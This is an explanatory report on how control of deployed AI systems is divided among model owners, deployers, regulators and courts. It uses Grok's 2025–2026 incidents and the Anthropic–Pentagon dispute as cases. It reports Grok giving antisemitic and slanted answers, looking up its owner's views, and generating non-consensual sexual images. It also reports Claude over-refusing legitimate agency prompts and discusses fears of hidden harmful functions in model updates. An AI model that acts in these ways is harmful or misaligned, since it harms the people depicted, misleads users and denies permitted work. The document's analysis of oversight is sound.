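# Who controls deployed AI systems: ownership, enforcement and standard-writing in few hands or many

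## The separate powers over an AI system in use

An AI system in use consists of a trained model, the computers it runs on, the instructions it works under, the contracts that cover it and the people who monitor it. Controlling such a system means deciding what it does, changing it and stopping it, and different parties often hold these powers. For example, the company that trained a model may have no say over how a customer's staff use the model's answers, while the customer, who bears the consequences of those answers, may be unable to keep the model running if the company decides to withdraw it.

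*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A hospital, for example, can run its appointment book exactly as it likes and still have no influence over the model that fills the book in. Because control takes the whole loop, one power alone is worth little. A party that can read a system's records but change nothing has little control over the system, as does one that can change everything but cannot see what the system is doing.

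### What there is to control

Most of the other powers come from having the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to change how it behaves. Owners release these changes as updates and withdraw old versions. Many owners also write a behaviour standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act. A system prompt does something similar on a smaller scale, through standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. Its writer can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

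One of the remaining powers is to set the usage terms, the contract or policy on what a customer may do with the model. The others are to decide who gets or loses an account, to keep logs of what users asked and what the model did, and to switch the model off.

Four roles recur in the control of deployed AI systems. The model owner holds the weights and can retrain, update or withdraw the model. The deployer puts the model into use for its own purposes or its customers'. The standard-setter writes the rules by which others judge the model, its owner or its deployer. The enforcer can make a party follow a rule by blocking access, ordering a stop, fining or refusing approval. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Anthropic is owner, standard-setter and enforcer for Claude because it owns the model, writes its constitution and closes the accounts of customers who break its terms.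 It is also the deployer when it offers Claude to the public in its own app. A hospital that writes a system prompt is a standard-setter too, on a small scale.

The border between owner and deployer can also move. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, write that the two roles blur in fine-tuning, when a customer trains a bought model further on the customer's own data. European Union law, which distinguishes a model from a system built on one, can turn a deployer into a provider. The customer's role can be divided too. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), which is about systems that infer what people think or feel, separates the institution that decides what such a system is for from the operator who maintains it and can roll it back or shut it down. In a small clinic, one person may hold both roles.

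### Three forms of delivery

Who holds each power depends heavily on how customers access the model. A hosted model runs on its owner's or a cloud company's servers, and customers use it over a network. An installed model is a copy inside the customer's own environment, where the owner may be unable to access it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run. The table shows the usual arrangement, but a contract can change several entries, especially in the middle column.

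| Power | Hosted | Installed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Owner, sometimes with a cloud host | Owner, plus the deployer's working copy | Anyone who downloads them |
| Retraining and updates | Owner | Owner makes updates; deployer usually decides when to install them | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Behaviour standard | Owner | Owner, as built into the installed version | Owner at release; afterwards whoever retrains a copy |
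| System prompt | Deployer, within the owner's terms | Deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Usage terms | Owner writes them and can enforce them by closing access | Owner and deployer agree them; enforcement is through the contract | Owner may attach a licence but cannot cut off a copy |
| Customer access | Owner or cloud host | Deployer, once the copy is in place | Nobody can withdraw it |
| Logs | Owner and deployer each hold some | Deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
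| Off switch | Owner for everyone; deployer for its own use | Deployer | Each holder for its own copy; nobody for all |

A cloud host complicates the first column because it can sometimes decide, for a few weeks, which model handles customers' requests. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its page on the withdrawal of old models, warns customers on cloud platforms to check which retirement dates apply to them. Databricks, a cloud company that serves other firms' models, has a *Retired models policy* that covers owners who retire a model at shorter notice than Databricks has promised its customers. Databricks may then temporarily redirect requests to a similar version, provided the price is the same and the replacement is backwards compatible.

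### Four questions, and a hospital's booking assistant

The table lists who holds each power but not how freely they can use it. The answers to four questions show this for each power: who can act alone, who can block another party's use of the power (a veto), who can see what was done, and how long a challenge takes.

Suppose a hospital builds a booking assistant on a hosted model. Patients type what they need, and the assistant finds a free slot and reserves it. The hospital buys access to the model under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

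The hospital controls the system prompt. It can tell the assistant at any time to stop offering Saturday appointments, and no outsider has to agree as long as the instruction stays within Anthropic's usage policy. Nobody inside the hospital can veto a change unless the hospital sets up a way to do so. *ContextNest* (2026) describes such a rule for the documents on which an AI system relies. Nobody may publish their own draft, and the software enforces this when a document changes status, so users cannot bypass it through the interface. Under that rule, a clerk who rewrote the referral criteria would need a colleague's approval before the assistant could use them.

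Anthropic, however, can retire the model itself without anyone else's consent. Its *Model deprecations* sets a minimum notice of 60 days for publicly released models, after which requests to the old model fail. The hospital has no vote on the retirement or the length of the notice, but it can test the replacement or switch to another provider.

The contract matters most for access. Anthropic may suspend the hospital if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk, that the law forbids it to supply the hospital, or that the hospital or any of its users is breaking the usage rules. A single patient's misuse could therefore be enough. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the cause is gone, but it accepts no liability for the consequences. If the hospital objects, it sends a notice of dispute, and 45 days of informal talks follow before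 either side can go to arbitration. Anthropic can also end the contract for no stated reason on 30 days' notice, so the contract can end two weeks before the dispute reaches an arbitrator. The hospital has one faster route, because the terms allow either side to seek equitable relief. In practice this means asking a court for an urgent order, and it is unclear whether a court would grant one over a booking assistant.

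Other owners write these clauses differently. Under the business agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025, OpenAI may suspend a customer if the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules or a security emergency makes it necessary. It can do so without prior notice if necessary, but it has no general right to end the contract on a month's notice. Informal talks to settle a dispute last 60 days. An American hospital would also have to sign a separate healthcare addendum before putting any patient data through the service. Even if a customer has bargained for better wording, OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, prevail wherever they conflict with the customer's own agreement.

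OpenAI and its customers also have unequal access to information about each other. OpenAI may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, so it can look at what passes through the assistant. A customer may ask once a year for a copy of an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's security.

The hospital and Anthropic can each shut off the assistant without the other's consent. The hospital can disconnect it and go back to the telephone, and Anthropic can cut the connection from its end. Neither can force the other to keep the assistant running, so it runs only while both agree.

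That asymmetry bears on a dispute about who ought to have the last word. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that final authority over a consequential action belongs with the organisation that authorises it and answers for it, such as a hospital. He says a model owner who decides such matters from a distance has "authority without consequence", because the owner knows the model best but does not know the local rules, the approval chain or the damage that one wrong act could do. Anthropic's terms already make the customer, here the hospital, responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit its purpose. Wang writes from a company and is arguing for a particular scheme of approvals and records, so he has an interest in his finding that five public frameworks support shared responsibility more than the owner's last word. He also concedes that owners should keep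 strong authority over whether a highly capable model is safe to release at all. In the hospital's case the dispute is narrower than it looks, because the hospital can already refuse any booking the assistant proposes but has no means of insisting on the service once the owner has refused.

### What a fleet adds

A fleet is many copies of a model, or many machines run by it, that one party can update or stop together. The hospital's assistant is part of a fleet because thousands of other customers use the same model.

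Anthropic chose the day in 2026 when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 would stop working, and every customer who used the models had to replace them. One company affected was Make, whose customers chain software tasks into automated workflows. Its 2026 notice, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, warned them that every request to either model after that day would return an error, and any workflow that still called one would fail.

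Errors spread the same way. If one of forty booking clerks misreads dates, somebody notices that the other thirty-nine read them differently. If an update makes a model misread dates, every assistant built on it starts doing so at once, leaving no differing results to expose the mistake. Repairs spread just as fast, which is the good argument for fleets, since the owner has to fix a fault only once. But whoever can push a repair can push any other change by the same route, and fewer people now handle a model's output before it takes effect. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture-capital firm's yearly account of corporate AI spending, reports that agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, account for 80% of the text that models process on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. OpenRouter is only one channel, and its users are developers, so the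 share in hospitals is surely lower.

### Market share measures something else

Market shares alone don't show how concentrated control is. The same account from Menlo Ventures, published in November 2026, gives Anthropic 55% of what companies spend on reaching models through a programming interface, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reported that the account was based on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies. Menlo is not a neutral source, since it lists Anthropic among its portfolio companies, and its website greeted the report's readers with congratulations to Anthropic on its stock-market listing.

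In January 2026, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) put OpenAI first in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, with about 56% of spending in a survey of 100 executives at very large firms. They work for Andreessen Horowitz and disclose that it invests in OpenAI. Timing cannot explain the whole gap between their figures and Menlo's, because Menlo already had Anthropic ahead for 2025, by 40% to 27%. The samples also differ, and the January survey left out AI coding start-ups, where Anthropic sells well. Still, each investor's figures favor the company it invests in. The two companies are closer when measured by customers instead of spending. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that 43.5% of American businesses were paying Anthropic in July 2026 and 39.7% were paying OpenAI. Google leads in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*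 (2026), with 68% of enterprises using its cloud or its Gemini models in production.

Even a figure that everyone accepted would not answer the four questions. A market can have five sellers of equal size, each with full control over its own model, including the standard, the terms, the updates and the off switch. Buyers in such a market can leave, and many are ready to, since 81% of the firms in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were testing or using three or more families of models. Leaving is a real check on sellers, but a weak one on any particular rule. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reported that some users balked at the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 model when it was released in June 2026. Those users could switch to a rival but could not rewrite the guardrails. If all the sellers adopt the same restriction, buyers cannot avoid it by switching. Conversely, a seller with most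 of the market might need a regulator's approval for every major change, and control over its model would then be less concentrated than control over any of the five.

Market share indicates how many people one owner's decision will reach. When measured by spending, it undercounts open models, which owners control least. In Menlo's figures, open models made up 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. Of the enterprises that answered VentureBeat's question, 27% could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, so they could not place themselves in the delivery table.

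### When many parties hold a piece

Spreading the powers out can also be dangerous, because the holders may fail to act together or in time. Chin and colleagues describe how a group can lose control without any opponent taking it, because its members cannot come together to choose a goal, the decision stalls, or they act at the wrong moment. Requiring several key-holders to approve a change guards against one reckless insider, but it also means one absent key-holder can delay an urgent repair. How much delay is tolerable depends on the power. A new behaviour standard can wait a month for signatures, but a booking assistant that is cancelling cancer appointments needs to be fixed immediately.

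The other failure occurs when each holder of a power assumes that a problem belongs to someone else. Suppose a hospital's assistant begins to double-book a clinic in the same week that a cloud host is redirecting requests to a newer version of the model. The hospital suspects the update, the owner points out that judging the answers is the customer's job, and the host has kept to its published policy. Any of them could investigate, but none has a clear duty to go first. An outside reviewer would not solve this, because *Governing Mental-State Inference* states that external review neither makes up for missing evidence nor transfers primary responsibility. One of the three must still take responsibility for the fault.

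## Grok: one company as owner, deployer and rule-writer

It is much easier to tell who is responsible for a fault in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2023. xAI trains the model and writes its system prompt. Grok has its own app and an account on X, the social network Musk controls, where anyone can tag it under a post and get a public reply. The hospital and Anthropic could each stop working with the other, but on X, Musk controls both Grok's owner and its deployer. His companies also decide whether a strange reply counts as a fault. xAI has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

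### Four faults in 2025

In February 2025, X users found a new line in Grok's public system prompt telling it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was working as it should. He was only partly right, because although users caught the change quickly, one employee, acting alone, had already changed the instructions for everyone who used Grok.

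Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for Grok's reply account on X again. For a few hours Grok brought up the "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. One came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Users noticed at once, and xAI reversed the change. The following evening it published a statement calling the change an "unauthorized modification", without naming who made it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that somebody had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

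xAI then promised three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that the automated systems missed.

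These remedies guard against a rogue employee, but the next fault did not come from one. In June a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk agreed, said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

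xAI apologised, rolled the prompt back for a time and had published an explanation by 12 July. Its staff had experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, and they blamed three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, so in a hateful thread it produced more hate. xAI did not call this change unauthorised. The power was the same as in February and May, but this time the company's leadership was using it, and no one else had to agree.

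Grok 4 came out on the evening of 9 July. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, was among those who noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. When asked about Israel and the Palestinians, for example, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and the user could see the search on the screen. xAI explained on 15 July that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI, so it searched for the views of xAI or Musk. xAI did not mention any instruction to do this, which suggests that the behavior came from training. xAI still corrected it through the prompt, six days after the launch, by adding a line that answers must come from independent analysis.

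### How far the prompts moved Grok's answers

The New York Times measured the effect of these changes. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its programming interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used at an earlier date. Asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt, but associated the left with more violent incidents under the 6 July prompt.

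By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mainly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the newspaper's summary, which FlowingData (2025) reproduces. A prompt can therefore change answers quickly but imprecisely, since instructions meant to push them in one direction pushed many in the other. The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the slant on X came from the instructions and not from the underlying model.

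The test used only 41 questions, and a move to the right or left does not show whether an answer became less accurate. The reporters also recreated old versions of Grok instead of recording them at the time, so the results do not reflect any prompt lines they did not have.

Musk's own part is clearest in an exchange that WBUR (2025) recounts. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning," and Grok's answer then became low fertility rates, an issue he champions. Since May, xAI employees have needed a review to make such a change to Grok's prompt, but the reviewers work for Musk.

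### What a published prompt shows and hides

Publishing Grok's instructions has worked as a check on xAI. It let users catch the February line, and in July it let Lucas Hansen, a programmer quoted in Fortune (2025), trace a rightward shift in Grok's answers to a specific edit while xAI's leadership was still content with it. It has since given prosecutors evidence. Virginia's lawsuit over sexualised images, filed in November 2026, quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and explained how to read words such as "teenage" and "girl", according to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, a copy of an Associated Press report.

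Readers of a published prompt have to trust that it is the one in use. When Grok began producing antisemitic output, Willison identified a line in the published files about politically incorrect claims as the likely cause. xAI blamed different lines, and Willison found that one of them, about offending the politically correct, was missing from the published history, so outsiders had been studying an incomplete text. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to update the files automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

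xAI seems to have since stopped updating the files. At the end of May 2026, a copy of SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks software projects, showed no changes to them for six months. A tracking page is weak evidence on its own, but Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts of its chat products. If both are right, xAI's main remedy from May 2025 lasted about half a year, and no law or contract that outsiders could invoke required xAI to continue it.

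Even a complete and current prompt does not show how a model was trained. Ian Bicking, a programmer whose comment Willison shared, doubted that the July prompt edit could explain Grok's antisemitic posts, because small prompt changes do not make other companies' models endorse Nazism. He thought the edit only released something that xAI's training had failed to prevent. Similarly, a reader of the prompt could not have predicted that Grok 4 would search for Musk's opinions. The prompt also does not show what was in the training data. xAI faces accusations that it trained Grok on images of child sexual abuse, and only someone with access to the data could confirm or refute them.

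### The images of January 2026

The next fault involved a different power, that of releasing a feature and setting its limits. In December 2025 Musk's companies gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and users began asking the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly on X. The same article gives a count of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million images of women and children, according to The News International's *EU to extend investigation into Grok, X recommenders’ systems under DSA* (2026).

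X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, and then only for users who did not pay, although the images were publicly visible and researchers were warning that some appeared to show children. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that this restriction "simply made that generation profitable". Later in January, X introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people, but *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Reuters found Grok continued to produce sexualised images when users explicitly said the subjects had not consented.

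In 2025 the company had blamed its own employees and instructions, but now it blamed "bad actors" among the users and said that it had acted promptly, punished accounts and notified the police. The lawsuits treat the weak safeguards as a business decision, and some evidence about staffing suggests the same. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

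### What outside enforcers did

Governments that could block the service were the fastest to enforce. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same on 11 January. A government can block a service without a finding of fault, but the block also cuts off everyone who was using Grok harmlessly.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Under the Online Safety Act, X must assess the risk of illegal content before significantly changing its service, take steps to keep such content from users and remove it swiftly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to have the site blocked. It must first issue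 a provisional decision and hear the company's reply. According to an October 2026 update, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not yet issued a provisional decision.

Ofcom made more progress where its legal powers were weakest. The Act does not cover some chatbots that talk only to their own user, and Ofcom said from the start that it could not investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app. It negotiated instead, and the company agreed to block the app from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothes, and later to keep pornographic images from users in Britain. These are real gains, but they depend on the company's cooperation.

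The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its network, and whether X owed the Commission a special risk report before the launch (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mention Grok, and that one of them rates the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X wrote these reports about itself and chose what to cover, so it also decided what counted as a fault in the documents that were supposed to check it.

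On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle described the case as still open. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but on other grounds: deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and blocking researchers' access to data. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, from December 2026, reports only one other fine under the Act so far, against the shopping site Temu. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that month, though Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators do not enforce existing ones.

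The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026, more than ten months after the flood of sexualized images. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that both states rely on their consumer protection laws and name SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence among the defendants. Because they named all three, the states don't have to settle in advance which of Musk's companies held which power.

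### The case for leaving it to the owner

A defender of Musk's discretion could argue that people disagree about politics, so a market in which chatbots have different characters may serve them better than one in which all chatbots give the same cautious answers. Musk sells Grok as less guarded than its rivals, and some people want that. After the release of Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok went to the top of Apple's app store, ahead of ChatGPT. Those who dislike its political answers can use another model. Rival companies also write their own behaviour standards without outside consent, and a public body with a veto over Grok's prompt would decide which political answers millions of people receive, a power that a government could abuse as easily as Musk can. Sole control also allows quick repairs, as in February 2025.

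This is a reasonable defence of an openly opinionated chatbot, as long as users can find out what its instructions are. The defence is weaker on X than in the app, because people on X see Grok's replies in threads where somebody else tagged it, and can avoid them only by leaving X or ignoring the account.

The defence fails for the people in the pictures. Many may never have used Grok, so they would have had no subscription to cancel and no terms to enforce. Competition gave Musk's companies little reason to protect them, because the people making the images were the customers and, after 8 January, paying customers. Suspending a user's account does not remove the copies of an image that others have already made. Ofcom could not help them individually either, because it judges a platform's systems and does not order the removal of particular posts.

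A decision before the launch in December 2025 would have protected them best. British and EU law both require a platform to assess the risks of a major change in advance, and the Commission's case depends partly on whether X should have sent it that assessment. But neither law makes the platform wait for a regulator's approval, so a company that had filed every report could still have released the feature on the day it chose.

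## Claude at the Pentagon: may the owner limit what the deployer does?

At the Pentagon, unlike on X, the model's owner and its deployer are separate organisations. Anthropic owns Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, deploys it. In 2026 they fought in two courts over whether Anthropic may prohibit some of the department's uses of the model. As part of a government, the department could respond to a supplier's refusal with powers that no hospital has.

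American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of the public record of what followed comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

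### The two limits

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. The department did not treat these bans as a security problem when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

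The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

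The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the dispute was mostly about who could rule these uses out. The department can change its policy on its own, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract term.

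Two episodes made the department more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a military customer could easily take this as a demand for a place in the chain of command. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation when talking to one of the department's software vendors. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei then assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not name anything the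 company had done to stop it.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. As Lin later pointed out, the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

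Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions Anthropic wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving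 the department for up to six months. Some agencies began cutting off Claude that same day.

On 3 March the department then issued formal determinations under two statutes that Anthropic was a risk. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code deals with the department's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lets agencies in general exclude risky suppliers. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

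### Contract terms, training and remote access

An owner can limit a deployer through the contract, the model's training or remote access to the running copy. The outcome of much of the litigation depended on the differences between these methods.

Anthropic's two bans were contract terms, which forbid a use but do not prevent it. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else before it could complain, sue or stop supplying new models.

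An owner can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model then refuses them wherever it runs, including on a closed network that the owner cannot reach. Such refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which had stricter limits than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

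With remote access, an owner can watch a running copy of a model, change it or switch it off. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot affect the model's answers. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was running on the department's systems. The installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by supplying a new one. The department and the cloud companies test the new model before the department approves it. The department could therefore veto any update, unlike customers of hosted models such as Claude Fable 5, which was shut down after an export order in June 2026.

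The department had started from the opposite assumption. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, the only risk analysis behind the section 3252 designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March. A second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates, and the government eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version.

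Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the department tests new models and decides when to install them. Tests only sample a model's behaviour, so they cannot rule out a well-hidden flaw. But the government offered no evidence that its testing would miss one, or that Anthropic had ever tried to plant one.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin had already suspended the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August she gave summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, mostly in Anthropic's favour.

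She first found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. Much of the evidence came from the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric. In his memorandum, Michael attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the department had worked under the same two bans for about two years without calling them a security risk.

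The government argued that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin concluded that signing would not have changed the assessment either, because the government also claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. That conclusion is open to question, since accepting a customer's terms gives the customer some reason to trust the supplier. The two quiet years are much harder for the government to explain.

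Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted, and Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only by suing. With earlier notice, the company could have corrected the mistake about remote access.

Her third ground was the statute, Section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as a law against covert attacks, not open arguments over contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped safeguards set by Congress and his own department. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but his letters to the committees did not discuss this. The department's rules assign the risk assessment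 to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also seeking the concession from Anthropic in negotiations.

As for Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic, the government conceded that no statute allowed it.

Lin's ruling did not give Anthropic a right to set the military's limits. Anthropic may insist on its two bans, but the ruling left the department free to refuse those terms, end its contracts lawfully and buy from someone else. Lin also rejected the claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers.

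### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

A company excluded under FASCSA must bring its challenge in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic did so on 9 March, the day it sued in California. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

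Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it in a way that denies, disrupts or otherwise affects its function. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's function by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks, and the risk that it will do so is a "certainty". Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he held that its motive was irrelevant under FASCSA.

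The lack of remote access did not save Anthropic because a refusal it has trained into Claude doesn't require anyone at the company to act. Claude can refuse in the middle of an operation, on a closed network, without Anthropic knowing. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

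The majority also required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the majority relied on two pieces of evidence. At one agency, Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

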